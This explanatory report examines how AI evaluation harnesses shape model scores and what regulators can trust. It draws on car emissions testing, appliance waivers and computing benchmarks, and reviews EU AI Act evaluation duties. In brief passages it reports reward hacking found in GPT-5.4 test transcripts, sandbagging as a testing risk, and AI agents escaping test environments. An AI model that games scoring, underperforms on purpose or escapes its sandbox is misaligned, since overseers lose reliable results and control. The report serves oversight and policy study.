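# Whether developers may modify AI evaluation harnesses, and whether regulators can rely on developer-reported results

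## What is an evaluation harness, and who relies on the results?

An evaluation harness is the software and instructions used to test an artificial intelligence (AI) model. A language model, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT and Claude, takes in text and produces more text. It cannot open a file, run a program or keep a record of its earlier actions on its own. The harness presents the task, carries out the actions specified in the model's output, returns the results and ends the run. Some engineers call it a scaffold.

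According to OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026), many evaluators used to treat models like chatbots, asking a question and judging the answer. Current models can do long jobs with tools, so the harness now partly determines how well they perform. The model's developer often builds the harness or adjusts one that somebody else built. Governments use the scores to judge whether a model is dangerous and whether its developer has obeyed the law. This is why people dispute whether developers may change the harness and whether officials can rely on the scores.

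The term "harness" has no settled definition. *InfoOrgBench* (2026), a test of how well AI systems organise scattered files, uses it for the layer that manages tools, context and the end of a run. *SpatialBench* (2025), a set of biology tasks, also includes the computing environment in which the model's code runs. For regulation, it helps to distinguish the harness from the wider set-up. The harness is the prompts, tools, context handling, retries and stopping rules around the model. The set-up adds the budget, the model's settings, its safeguards, the tasks and the scoring rule. *Harness-Bench* (2026), which compares harnesses on office-style work, depends on this distinction because it fixes the task conditions and scoring rules while letting each harness behave as it normally would.

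### One task from start to finish

Suppose an evaluator wants to know whether a model can break into a poorly defended computer. The evaluator builds a mock company server inside a sandbox, an isolated machine with no route to the internet, and hides a code word on it for the model to find.

The harness first assembles the model's context, which is the text the model will read. It contains standing instructions, a description of the task, and a list of tools with a line on how to use each. The model replies with a request to scan the server with the command-line tool. That reply is only text, so the harness has to read it, check its format, run the command in the sandbox and add the output to the context. If the request had contained a typing error, one harness might have returned an error message and another might have ended the run. The model now reads the longer context and picks its next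 action. At step 6 it opens a configuration file and finds a password.

By step 40 the accumulated text has nearly filled the context window, which is the most text the model can take in at once. To make room, this harness has the model summarise the older steps, replaces them with the summary and keeps the last ten steps in full. The summary mentions the configuration file but leaves out the password, so the model spends the next 25 steps searching for the password again.

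The harness stops the run at step 80, the limit the evaluator set. The model has not submitted a code word, so the scorer, a short program that compares the submission with the right answer, records a failure. The evaluator then repeats the task four times, because a model's results vary from run to run. In one of these attempts, the summary happens to keep the password, and the model finds the code word at step 58.

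In its guidance for engineers, Anthropic, the developer of Claude, calls each attempt at a task a trial, the scoring logic a grader, and the complete record of a trial a transcript. The evaluator here has transcripts of five trials, one of them successful, and can accurately report either a 20% success rate or a task solved within five attempts. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from an international network of public AI bodies in nine countries and the European Union, warns that the choice between such figures changes what the test measures, and asks evaluators to document their choice.

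### Why "the model's score" is shorthand

Wang, Zhao and Ding (2026), in *MedicalHarness*, a study of AI systems on medical tasks, put this loop into symbols. A harness *h* consists of three procedures, *C*, *U* and *T*. At each step *t* there is a state *s*, which holds the history, the files and the remaining budget. The loop then runs as follows until *T* gives the signal to stop:

- *c*ₜ = *C*(*s*ₜ): the harness builds the context from the state.
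- *a*ₜ ~ π(· | *c*ₜ): the model produces an action, with some randomness, given that context.
- (*o*ₜ, *s*ₜ₊₁) ~ *U*(· | *s*ₜ, *a*ₜ): the harness executes the action, collects the observation *o* and updates the state.

A scorer *R* then turns the whole transcript into a number between 0 and 1. The model's choice of action appears only in the middle line. In the server example, the model wrote the summary that left out the password, but the harness prompted the model to summarize at that point and showed it the summary instead of the full record.

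Averaging over tasks and trials gives the figure that people publish, and its general form is

score = *F*(model, harness, budget, tasks, scorer) + chance.

"The model's score" is the value of this function for one particular choice of the last four arguments. Wang and colleagues therefore treat a score as a property of a model-harness pair. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (Guo, Hao and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, does the same and defines an agent (an AI system that pursues a task over many steps) as a model plus a harness. *InfoOrgBench* likewise combines nine models with five harnesses and counts 45 systems.

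*Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) argues that scores are usually published with the model's name and no other details of the evaluation, so readers take them for a fact about the model, a sign of progress in the field or a forecast of how a product will perform. The omission matters because measured differences between harnesses can be large.

A developer who wants a different result, for good or bad reasons, can make changes in many places. The table lists the main ones, of which the first four are part of the harness and the rest are part of the wider set-up.

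| Part | What it does | In the server task |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Tells the model the task, the rules and the form of the answer | A hint to check configuration files first would save steps |
| Tools | Fix what the model can do beyond writing text | Without a network scanner, the model has to write its own |
| Memory | Controls how much of the earlier work the model still sees | A notes file could have preserved the password |
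| Retries | Fix what follows an error or a malformed request | One typing error could end the run |
| Budget | Caps the tokens, attempts, time or money for a task | The run stopped at 80 steps with the search unfinished |
| Reasoning setting | Sets how much the model works through before it answers | A higher setting costs more and usually helps |
| Safeguards | Block or refuse harmful requests when switched on | The model may decline to attack the server at all |
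| Model version | Fixes which build of the model sits inside the harness | A later build may do better, or refuse more |
| Task subset | Selects which tasks count towards the score | Leaving out the hardest servers raises the average |
| Scoring rule | Turns transcripts into a number | 20%, or "solved within five attempts" |

NAAIMES points out that copies of a model with the same name may differ materially in capability, because the companies hosting it can serve it with different context lengths or in a numerically compressed form. Most budgets are measured in tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes, and providers usually charge by the token.

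Some of these changes are part of competent testing. Elicitation is an evaluator's effort to draw out a model's strongest performance, largely by adjusting the items in the table, such as by giving clearer instructions, better tools or more time. NAAIMES use the word slightly more broadly, to mean bringing out a capability to whatever level the test's purpose requires. Too little effort leads to under-elicitation, where the test misses a capability the model has. Too much tuning on the test questions fits the set-up to those questions, so the score overstates how well the model would do on new ones. To prevent this, the NAAIMES guide recommends dividing the questions beforehand. Evaluators try out changes on one part, typically 70 to 80% of the questions, and take the final score from a separate part that they have not looked at. They also record every setting they tried and discarded.

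### Validity, comparability and reproducibility

Validity is the degree to which a result supports the claim drawn from it, so the same score can be valid evidence for a modest claim but not for an ambitious one. Specialists distinguish construct validity, which is whether a test measures the concept it is supposed to measure, from external validity, which is whether its results carry over to real conditions.

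Two models' scores are comparable when a difference between them reflects a difference between the models. The usual way to achieve this is to test every model with the same standard harness. NAAIMES insist on identical scoring in every comparison but allow more variation in prompts and settings, because a prompt that suits a model badly reveals little about what that model can do. A provider-specific harness, which uses features the developer built for its own model, may draw out more of the model's ability but make its scores harder to compare with those of other models.

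A result is reproducible if someone else who repeats the test with the same model, harness, tasks and other settings gets the same result, apart from chance variation. Rerunning the test with nothing changed shows how large that variation is.

Reproducibility is the easiest of the three to demonstrate, but a reproducible result can still be invalid. Suppose the evaluator in the server example had accidentally left the code word in a public log file, and the model reads the log at step 2 and submits the word. Every rerun, in any laboratory, would give 100% without showing that the model can break into a server. A milder version of this happened with OpenAI's GPT-5.4. The research organisation METR estimates a model's time horizon, the length of task (in human working time) that the model can complete with a given reliability. According to OpenAI, METR first estimated GPT-5.4's time horizon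 at roughly 13 hours. Human reviewers then read transcripts and found that some of the successes came from reward hacking, which means scoring by a shortcut without doing the intended work. Counting only the other successes lowered the estimate to about 6 hours. Rerunning the same automatic scorer would presumably have kept giving an estimate near 13 hours.

Official guidance on these matters is new. In a January 2026 notice accompanying its draft *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology wrote that consistent practices for validity, transparency and reproducibility "are only beginning to emerge".

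### Who runs the tests

Developers run many evaluation harnesses themselves. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, a news report from December 2026, attributes most public data on model safety to developers' own testing. The claim appears in coverage of a company launching an alternative to that testing, but nothing else in the field suggests it is wrong.

A developer may pay outside evaluators or only give them access, which can matter as much as money. Since GPT-5, METR and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, have been able to read the reasoning traces of OpenAI's models (the intermediate text that a model writes before it answers). OpenAI also sends outside evaluators advice on elicitation and asks them to run at least a baseline in Codex, its own harness. Testing in Codex makes sense because users will use the model there, but it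 also means that the developer can end up designing much of an outside test.

Benchmark owners write a fixed set of tasks and publish scores on it. Gray Swan, a safety company, does this in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which has 17 benchmarks and 78 model reports. The company keeps its questions private so that they stay out of training data. It says it pays for its public evaluations itself and controls the findings.

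Public institutes test models for governments but may have no power over the developers. The American one, part of NIST, is the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), until recently the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026) reports that it had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some on unreleased models, under agreements with the companies. MeriTalk's *NIST Launches AI Technology Evaluation Program* describes a separate NIST programme that runs models on data their developers have never seen, with common metrics and scoring. The centre also worked with the company Scale AI on a 600-question chemistry benchmark, and FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* reports that Scale has run about 30 models on it.

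Regulators can compel developers to act as well as test their models. The clearest example is the European Commission's AI Office, which enforces the EU's AI Act against providers of general-purpose models. Since 2 August 2026, it has been able to demand documents, run its own evaluations and request corrective measures. ITPro's *Capgemini to lead EU consortium for AI safety and cyber risk assessment* reports that a consortium led by the consultancy Capgemini, with the firm Wavestone and France's national testing laboratory, will support the office by building tools for cyber evaluations and carrying out assessments on demand.

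### What officials use the results for

One use is to decide whether a model crosses a danger threshold, such as being able to give serious help to someone attacking a power grid. The official needs to know the most the model can do, so strong elicitation is appropriate, and a low score is reassuring only if the evaluators tried hard. Safeguards interfere with this measurement, and Edwards notes that developers frequently give the American institute versions with safeguards reduced or removed.

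Officials also want to know whether the safeguards are sufficient. Testing this requires leaving them on, in the form users will encounter, while the tester acts as a determined attacker. The Scale benchmark serves partly to show where safeguards fall short. It asks chemistry questions with both harmless and harmful applications, and the models still answered most of the questions they had identified as potentially dual-use. A refusal counts as a success in this kind of test, but in a test of the danger threshold it prevents the tester from measuring the model's knowledge.

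Evaluation results are also used to check whether a developer has met a legal duty. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, which developers may sign voluntarily, requires model evaluations to demonstrate internal validity, external validity and reproducibility, according to a footnote in the NAAIMES guide. (Internal validity means, roughly, that the result comes from the capability under test and not from a flaw in the test.) The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. According to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, told reporters in Lisbon that the requests covered how companies use external experts to test their models, which she described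 as an obligation under the Act for very capable models. She also said that the Commission had learned of some incidents from the press, although companies must report them. Those incidents involved AI agents that had escaped their test environments, but regulators depend in much the same way on what companies choose or manage to pass on about test scores.

Documents do not entirely remove that dependence. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, argues that providers still decide for themselves what counts as a conclusive evaluation and when to stop testing, and that no one requires them to disclose these as decisions. She is arguing for a public taxonomy of such choices, and the AI Office can run its own evaluations, which makes it somewhat less dependent on providers' choices. But in the server example, the step limit, the summary rule and the number of attempts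 were all such choices, and a file containing only the final score would show none of them.

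## How do other testing regimes treat changes to a prescribed procedure?

Makers of cars, washing machines and computer processors also test their own products or pay laboratories to do so, and can gain from a favourable set-up. Their regulators usually start by prescribing the procedure in detail. A car's fuel consumption, like a model's score, depends partly on the test conditions. The same car burns more fuel on a cold day, on a hill or with the air conditioning running. If every manufacturer chose its own conditions, buyers could not compare two cars, and officials could not tell whether a good result came from the engine or from easy conditions. A written procedure also lets outsiders repeat the test and check the figure.

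When someone wants to depart from a prescribed procedure, or builds a product that the procedure does not suit, regulators and benchmark owners have four main responses. They forbid the change, approve it after examining the reasons, allow it if the tester reports the result separately, or retest the product under conditions that the maker did not choose. Most combine several of these responses, and the history of car testing shows why.

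### A test that the car could recognise

A car's official emissions figure normally comes from a laboratory test. Technicians put the car on a chassis dynamometer, which lets the driven wheels turn while the car stays in place, and drive it to a prescribed schedule of speeds. *How They Did It*, by Contag, Li and colleagues, gives the American city cycle as an example. It lasts 1,877 seconds, covers 17.77 km at an average of 34 km/h and imitates an urban trip with frequent stops. The procedure also fixes the laboratory temperature and the condition of the vehicle. Because all of this is public, an independent laboratory can repeat the test, but a manufacturer can also design a car around it, a practice known as "cycle beating".

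American law bans the worst form of this, the defeat device, which is anything that makes a car's emission controls less effective in conditions reasonably expected in normal use. The law makes exceptions for conditions that the official test substantially includes, protecting the vehicle against damage or accident, starting the engine, and emergency vehicles. European law has a very similar definition.

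General Motors violated the ban with Cadillacs built from 1991 to 1995. Official tests at the time ran with the air conditioning off, so the cars' software used a running air conditioner as a signal that no test was under way. It then enriched the fuel mixture to fix a stalling problem, which pushed carbon monoxide emissions above the limit. GM paid an $11 million fine and had to recall the cars.

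Volkswagen's version was far more elaborate. Contag and colleagues reconstructed it from the engine computer's code and from technical documents that circulate among car-tuning enthusiasts. The software worked by elimination:

1. When the engine started, the software checked the air pressure and the temperatures of the coolant, fuel and oil. Almost any ordinary start passed, and the car began the trip in its clean, test-compliant mode.
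2. The software then compared the distance travelled with the time elapsed. It stored pairs of curves, each pair marking the least and the most distance that a car could have covered at a given moment of an official test.
3. If the car strayed outside one pair of curves, the software ruled out the matching test for the rest of the trip. By December 2014, firmware for the Passat held ten such profiles. Three of them also included a check on the steering wheel, which a driver on a dynamometer has no need to turn: an angle of more than 20 degrees, held for about a second, ruled out the test.
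4. Once the software had ruled out every stored profile, it switched the engine to its road settings.

Under this design, a car that kept its low-emission settings on an ordinary road lost some performance and wore faster, but a car that switched to road settings on the dynamometer would have failed certification. The wear mattered commercially. Recirculating more exhaust gas lowers nitrogen oxides but produces more soot, and New York's attorney general alleged that Volkswagen's soot filter would have lasted only 50,000 miles in normal use, when the company had to meet a 120,000-mile standard.

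Volkswagen did not change the test procedure. Technicians followed the prescribed speed curve on accurate equipment and correctly recorded the car's emissions during that half-hour. The result was reproducible but had almost no validity as evidence of emissions in ordinary driving, and a rule that only forbade changes to the procedure would not have prohibited the software. The ban eventually worked because it covered the car's behaviour outside the test.

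The US ban on defeat devices took years to enforce against Volkswagen. The cars passed their official tests, and their excess emissions came to light after researchers at West Virginia University drove some of them on ordinary roads with portable measuring equipment. The US Environmental Protection Agency's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations* reports that about 590,000 American cars from model years 2009 to 2016 had defeat-device software, and that some emitted up to 40 times the permitted nitrogen oxides. Volkswagen pleaded guilty to three felonies and agreed to pay a $2.8 billion criminal penalty and $1.5 billion to resolve civil claims, on top of earlier multi-billion-dollar settlements. A week after its first notice of violation, the agency announced that it would screen for defeat devices from then on. Fleet Maintenance's *EPA sends Notice of Violation of the Clean Air Act to Volkswagen*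 reports that the agency wrote to manufacturers that its confirmatory tests would include additional evaluations for this purpose.

Contag and colleagues also tried to catch such software by examining its code. They wrote a program that searches engine firmware for code comparing a trip with stored curves, and it found potential defeat devices in 406 of 926 firmware images. A typical image took under two minutes. The program was not built to detect other kinds of defeat device, such as the simpler, timer-based one the researchers found in the Fiat 500X. Official emission tests are short, so a car with a timer can limit its emissions for about as long as a test lasts and then let them rise.

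### Lawful tuning, and testing on the road

A manufacturer can also widen the gap between laboratory and road results without breaking any rule. The old European test for carbon dioxide, the New European Driving Cycle (NEDC), left many details open within limits. A manufacturer could run the test near the warm end of the permitted temperature range or start with a fully charged battery. Each of these choices, which engineers called flexibilities, saved a little fuel.

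*From Laboratory to Road* (2015), a study involving the International Council on Clean Transportation, a research organisation, estimated that permitted choices in dynamometer testing explained more than half of the gap between cars' official and real carbon dioxide emissions. About a tenth came from technologies such as stop-start systems, which save more fuel on the test cycle than in everyday driving. Equipment that the test ignored, such as air conditioning, also added to the gap. The shares are uncertain, but they suggest that the permitted choices were the largest single cause.

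In September 2017, the European Union began replacing the NEDC with a stricter and more realistic laboratory test, the Worldwide Harmonised Light Vehicles Test Procedure (WLTP). The ICCT expected the new test to cut the gap roughly in half, but the organisation's Peter Mock warned that it contained new loopholes and that the gap could grow again, as CleanTechnica's *ICCT* (2017) reported.

The immediate effect was larger than that. In a press release, the ICCT put the 2018 gap at 33% for cars approved under the old test and 8% for cars approved under the new one. The gap then began to widen, as official values fell by about 7.3% between 2018 and 2022 while emissions on the road fell by only 2.3%. Starting from 8%, the gap would have reached about 14% by 2022 (1.08 × 0.977 ÷ 0.927 ≈ 1.14). The analysis behind these figures, the ICCT's *On the Way to 'Real-World' CO2 Values?* (2024), uses fuel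 records that drivers of about 162,600 cars entered on a website. People who log their fuel are probably not typical drivers, but the same kind of volunteer supplied the records throughout, so the change over time is better evidence than the exact size of the gap. It is harder to say how much of the growth came from deliberate tuning to the new test.

A better test narrowed the gap considerably but did not keep it narrow. The EU has added two kinds of checks on actual driving. For air pollutants such as nitrogen oxides, it requires an on-road test with portable instruments, and the car must stay below a set limit. The limit was generous at first, allowing new types of car from September 2017 to emit 2.1 times the laboratory limit for nitrogen oxides. That was still much stricter than having a limit that applied only in the laboratory. The ICCT's *VW defeat devices* page describes testing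 outside the official approval conditions that found nitrogen oxides at up to 20 times the limit. An on-road trip also has no fixed pattern of speed over time, so software cannot recognise it by the method that Volkswagen used.

The EU relies on monitoring for carbon dioxide. According to the European Environment Agency, new cars have had to carry fuel-consumption meters since 2021, and the European Commission must use the data to check whether the official values still represent real driving. The Commission's report on the data explains that this matters because EU emission targets apply to the official values, so they reduce real emissions only as far as those values are accurate. The meters also settle the objection about volunteers, since the ICCT's *On the Way to 'Real-World' CO2 Values?* (2026) uses readings from about 8 million cars.

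These readings showed that a manufacturer could follow the official procedure exactly, without any tuning, and still report a figure that was far too low. The procedure assumes how much of a plug-in hybrid's driving is powered by mains electricity. According to *Smoke screen*, a campaign group's report based on the official meter data, plug-in hybrids registered in 2021 emitted 3.5 times their official carbon dioxide values, and those registered in 2023 emitted 4.9 times. The group attributes most of the gap to flawed assumptions about electric driving. It campaigns against weakening the planned correction, but the underlying readings come from the cars themselves.

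### Asking permission to change the test

A manufacturer has a fair reason to want a different test procedure when the prescribed one misrepresents its product, and American appliance regulation has a formal route for such cases. The Department of Energy prescribes a test procedure for each type of appliance. The manufacturer runs it on a sample of units, certifies the result to the department, and must base its public claims about energy use on the same procedure.

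Under 10 CFR 430.27, any interested person may petition the US Department of Energy to waive the test procedure for a particular product model. The petitioner must show that a design feature either prevents the prescribed test from being run or makes its results so unrepresentative of the model's true energy or water use that comparisons would be materially inaccurate. The petition must also describe any alternative procedure the petitioner knows of. The department publishes the petition and takes comments from competitors and others before deciding. If it grants a waiver, it must also propose an amendment to the general procedure to remove the need for the waiver.

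The U.S. Department of Energy's test procedure for clothes washers set the weight of the test laundry by drum size, using a table that stopped at 3.8 cubic feet. Whirlpool and other companies then built larger machines, for which the procedure gave no proper load. They petitioned to use an extended table, the department granted the waivers, and in 2012 it added a longer table to the procedure for everyone. An AI developer who complains that a standard harness puts its model at a disadvantage is making a similar argument. Under the appliance rules, however, the developer would have to make that argument publicly before using a different harness, and competitors could respond.

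Besides requiring certification, the department can obtain units of a model and have an accredited laboratory test them. If the model fails, the department can order the manufacturer to stop selling it and seek civil penalties. These tests use the prescribed procedure, or the alternative that a waiver allows. They are good at catching units that are worse than the sample the manufacturer tested, and figures that were invented. They are much less suited to catching a product that detects the test procedure, as Volkswagen's cars did, because it would detect the procedure again and pass.

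Laboratories have their own rule on deviations. ISO/IEC 17025 is the international standard against which accreditation bodies judge whether a testing laboratory is competent. Clause 7.2.1.7 of its 2017 edition, as *Selection and Verification of Methods* sets it out, permits a deviation from a method only if four conditions hold:

- The laboratory has documented the deviation.
- It has a technical justification.
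- Someone has authorised it.
- The customer has accepted it.

Suppose a customer sends a laboratory a component that is too long for the chamber in the prescribed test. The laboratory could test a shortened piece, but only after recording the change, showing on technical grounds that the change would not spoil the result, obtaining authorisation and getting the customer's agreement. A laboratory must also verify that it can perform a method properly before adopting it, and repeat the verification as far as necessary when the issuing body revises the method.

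The customer's acceptance protects a customer who wants an accurate answer. In certification, the customer is often the manufacturer, who wants to pass, so its agreement to a favourable deviation protects nobody else. The standard partly allows for this. The accreditation body PJLA's checklist for its assessors (2017) covers whether a laboratory's work meets the requirements of regulatory authorities as well as those of its customers. A regulator can therefore forbid deviations that a customer would accept, but only if it has put that requirement in writing. The standard also covers the decision rule, which sets how uncertainty in the measurement counts towards a pass or a fail. According to *General Accreditation Guidance* (2018), from the Australian accreditation body NATA, a laboratory that declares a product compliant must agree the rule with the customer when it reviews the request,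 and include it in its report. This prevents the laboratory from quietly choosing a lenient rule after seeing a borderline result.

### Publishing two results

Benchmark owners in computing have less power than a regulator, and their users have more varied purposes. Some buyers of a processor want to know how fast it runs ordinary software without tuning, while others have engineers who will tune every program. A single prescribed set-up would serve one group badly.

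The Standard Performance Evaluation Corporation (SPEC), an industry body, defines two kinds of result for its CPU benchmarks. In these benchmarks, the tester compiles a set of real programs, translating their source code into processor instructions, and then times them. Compilers have many optional settings, called flags, that can make the programs run faster. Under SPEC's rules for its CPU 2026 suites, the tester must produce the "base" result using the same flags for every program in a given language within a suite. For the "peak" result, the tester may choose flags separately for each program, and may first run a program on training data so that the compiler can use information from that run. Testers must disclose the base result but may leave out the peak result.

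SPEC's base results are only partly standardised. SPEC supplies the programs and forbids testers to modify them except in very restricted circumstances, but each tester chooses its own compiler and common flags. A base result resembles one from an AI developer that uses its own harness unchanged across tasks, while a peak result resembles one from a developer that tunes its harness for each task. Neither is equivalent to testing all competitors with one standard harness.

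SPEC grants exceptions on narrower terms than the Department of Energy. If a program will not compile or run correctly on some machine, the tester can ask SPEC's committee to approve a special flag for that program, even in base. The committee will normally refuse unless the flag is essential, and it looks for solutions that do not affect speed. A tester who cannot run the benchmarks as specified may seek approval only for performance-neutral alternatives. Unlike an appliance waiver, which is supposed to correct a misleading figure, a SPEC exception is not supposed to affect the reported figure.

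SPEC also requires testers to describe every condition that affects performance, in enough detail for someone else to obtain the same components and reproduce the result. Anyone who publishes a figure that does not follow the rules must mark it as an estimate next to the number. If a licensee publicises an unmarked score, any SPEC member may demand the raw file of the run, which must be available to interested members within ten working days. In SPEC's example, a company publicises a score of 1,000, and a competitor learns from the file that the run used 50 chips. The competitor can then advertise that its own system scored 999 with 25 chips.

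MLPerf, a set of benchmarks run by the industry group MLCommons, tests the hardware and software that run AI models, not the models themselves. According to MLCommons' *Benchmark Suite Results*, submitters in the "closed" division must use the same model as the reference implementation, so that the results compare hardware or software frameworks on equal terms. In the "open" division, they may use a different model or retrain one. Each benchmark's specification also fixes the input data, the pre-processing and the required accuracy (AIwire, 2025). Companies in the closed division can still improve their systems and software.

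A label helps only if it is reported with the result. Under MLCommons' *MLPerf Results Messaging Guidelines*, anyone who compares two results must identify differences in division, version and verification status in the main text, table or figure. Anyone who compares an open result with a closed one must also explain how the open result would not have qualified as closed. Nobody may compare an MLPerf result with one produced outside MLPerf's rules. These conditions supply the details that *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* found missing from published AI scores. An open result may still be the best evidence of what a product can do for a customer who uses it in that way.

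### Tuning that helps only on the benchmark

Both organisations allow some tuning but forbid tuning that works only on the benchmark. A copy of MLPerf's *Inference rules* bars systems from detecting a benchmark and behaving differently for it, as Volkswagen's cars did in emissions tests. It also bars implementations from encoding any information about the content of the input data, and treats results that nobody can replicate as invalid. MLPerf's submission rules provide for source code, compliance testing and a review committee.

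SPEC enforced its ban on a large scale in 2024. It ruled that a version of Intel's compiler had sped up one program, which appears in two of the CPU 2017 suites, by using "a priori knowledge of the SPEC code and dataset". SPEC attached the ruling to the affected results, and the server hardware site ServeTheHome reproduced it. SPEC said that the compiler's transformation had narrow applicability and that it would publish no more results using it, but it left the old results in its database for historical reference. Tom's Hardware's *Industry group invalidates 2,600 official Intel CPU benchmarks* counted more than 2,600 affected results, mostly from machines with Intel's fourth-generation Xeon processors.

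A trick on one program can raise the headline score because of the way SPEC combines its results. Each program's ratio *r* compares its running time on a reference machine with its time on the machine under test, and the overall score is the geometric mean of the ratios:

score = (*r*₁ × *r*₂ × … × *r*ₙ)^(1/*n*)

If one program in a suite of ten runs 40% faster, the suite's score is multiplied by 1.4^(1/10), or about 1.034. (The 40% is an illustration, not a measurement of Intel's gain.) The machine then looks 3.4% faster overall to a buyer, even though the other nine programs run exactly as before. That difference could decide which processor ranks first when scores are close.

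The companies that submitted marked results had not necessarily written the offending code. ServeTheHome's example is a result for a Dell server that used Intel's compiler. Similarly, in cars, Contag and colleagues found strong evidence that Bosch, which made the engine computers, created the defeat devices that Volkswagen and Fiat enabled. Asking the tester whether it changed anything may therefore miss a change made by its supplier.

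SPEC has no independent auditor and assumes in its rules that testers are honest. It uses peer review before publishing results on its site, but thousands of results had accumulated there before it ruled against the compiler. Each result listed the compiler used, as the disclosure rules required, so SPEC could identify which ones to mark.

SPEC's rules for CPU 2026 include a test for a "benchmark special", a method tuned so narrowly to a SPEC program that it would not reasonably apply to independently written software. A method counts as one if a benchmark's name or file path triggers it, or if it depends on information its author could only have obtained from the benchmark. SPEC clears a method if it speeds up a piece of independent, real-world code by more than 1.75%, comparing the median of ten runs with the method on to the median of ten with it off. If both rules apply, or neither does,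 SPEC considers more subjective signs, such as whether the conditions that trigger the method are too specific to arise in a real program.

The 1.75% threshold is low. A method that doubles the speed of a benchmark program and improves one outside program by 2% could pass, unless someone shows that it relies on the benchmark's name, code or other inside information. But developers of AI harnesses could supply the same kind of evidence. If a new way of summarising earlier steps raises a model's score, the developer can run independently written tasks several times with it and several times without it, then publish the difference.

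## What do AI laws require of a developer's own tests?

The European Union and the American states that regulate the most advanced AI models do not prescribe a harness, so developers mostly choose their own tasks, prompts, tools and budget. American washing-machine makers, by contrast, must follow an official test procedure that specifies even the weight of the laundry. The EU comes closest to regulating the choice of harness, because it expects developers to test hard enough to bring out dangerous capabilities, which often means changing the harness. California, New York and Illinois mainly regulate what developers publish about their tests. China comes nearer to a fixed procedure by setting minimum numbers of questions and minimum pass rates, but companies may test their own products.

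### The evaluation duty in the EU

Since 2 August 2025, *Article 55* of the EU AI Act has required providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to evaluate those models "in accordance with standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". Systemic risk is, roughly, a danger of large-scale harm that comes with the most advanced capabilities. The evaluation must include documented adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model do harm.

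The article does not name an official harness, though the word "standardised" might suggest one. "Standardised" is also hard to reconcile with "state of the art". Standards bodies often take years to agree on a method, and AI testing changes much faster, so a protocol can easily be both standardised and out of date.

The detail is in a code of practice that independent experts wrote and the Commission published on 10 July 2025. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), signing is voluntary, but companies that sign and follow the code can use it to show that they comply with the Act. The Commission promises them less administrative work and more legal certainty than companies that show compliance in other ways. It lists 21 full signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety and security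 chapter, the one that covers evaluations. Meta is not on the list. Companies that don't sign must still obey Article 55 and show in some other way that they do.

*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues) states at the outset that adherence is not conclusive evidence of compliance. In principle, the AI Office could find that a company had signed and followed the code but still not met its duties.

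### How hard a developer has to test

Appendix 3 of the safety chapter sets the standard for evaluations. Its part on elicitation, which bears most directly on the harness, requires developers to use state-of-the-art techniques to minimise the risk of under-elicitation. They must also minimise the risk that the model deceives its testers, for instance by sandbagging (deliberately underperforming). The suggested methods include adapting the computing power, rate limits, tools and "scaffolding" (the harness), writing better prompts and training the model further. Under the code, developers are therefore expected to adjust the harness to suit their own models, and they may be in breach if they leave a weak harness unchanged.

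The code sets two minimum levels of effort:

- Testers must match the elicitation abilities of the people who might misuse the model in the scenario under study.
- Testers must match the way people are expected to use the model, for example by giving it tools and a harness equivalent to those in the products that will contain it.

In the earlier example, the model lost a password when its harness summarised the old steps. If the scenario is a criminal gang breaking into company servers, the gang could easily add a notes file to preserve the password, and could let the model run for more than 80 steps. A developer that relied on the 20% success rate would have to explain why a gang could not make these changes.

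Developers write their own risk scenarios, so they partly decide how capable that gang is. For the separate purpose of protecting models from theft, the code describes outside attackers as a group comparable to ten experienced professionals, with several months and up to €1 million to spend. It gives no such figures for elicitation, so a developer whose scenario involves a lone amateur can justify a much weaker set-up than one whose scenario involves an organised group.

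Because tests must match expected use, a provider-specific harness is sometimes the right one. If customers will run a model in Codex, a test in a plainer harness may miss some of what they can do with it. The code does not require a second test in a standard harness. Developers must report how scores compare across versions of their model and across test settings, but not how the model compares with a rival's. The European rules are designed to find dangers, and they do little to make scores comparable between developers.

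The code requires internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. Samwald and colleagues ask for results as accurate as scientifically possible in the test setting, but they give only examples of how to demonstrate each quality. A developer might use large samples, repeat the test with different prompts and safeguards, read the transcripts, record how the test environment differs from real conditions, or give the AI Office its code and data.

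The standards in Appendix 3 apply to the full risk assessment, which a developer must complete at least before it puts a model on the market. Between full assessments, the developer runs lighter tests at trigger points it chooses, such as a certain amount of training, and these do not have to meet the standards. The results of these tests help determine whether a full assessment is due, so a weak harness there could delay one.

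The code also covers the time and resources that good elicitation requires. It describes at least 20 business days as appropriate for most risks and test methods. Testing teams must have enough computing budget for long runs and reruns, and enough engineering support to fix bugs and refusals that would artificially lower the result. They must also have adequate access to the model, including the version with the fewest safeguards.

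### What the developer sends to the AI Office

Before a model goes on the market, a signatory must send the AI Office a Model Report. The report must include every evaluation result relevant to understanding the model's systemic risks, and describe the tasks, the scoring, the elicitation and how the developer ran the tests. It must also compare the risks of the model with safeguards in place to those of the fully elicited model. The AI Office should therefore learn much more about the harness than readers of a published score usually do.

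The developer still decides which results are relevant. The code does not expressly call for developers to report the set-ups they tried and discarded, although the NAAIMES guide recommends recording them. This supports Martino Lena's complaint that regulators cannot see the choices behind an evaluation.

The report must also contain at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. If one transcript in ten contained reward hacking, five random transcripts would include a case only 41% of the time (1 − 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.41). The AI Office would need 29 transcripts for a 95% chance of seeing one. Five is a reasonable starting point because the Office can ask for more, but five samples without reward hacking are poor evidence that the test had none.

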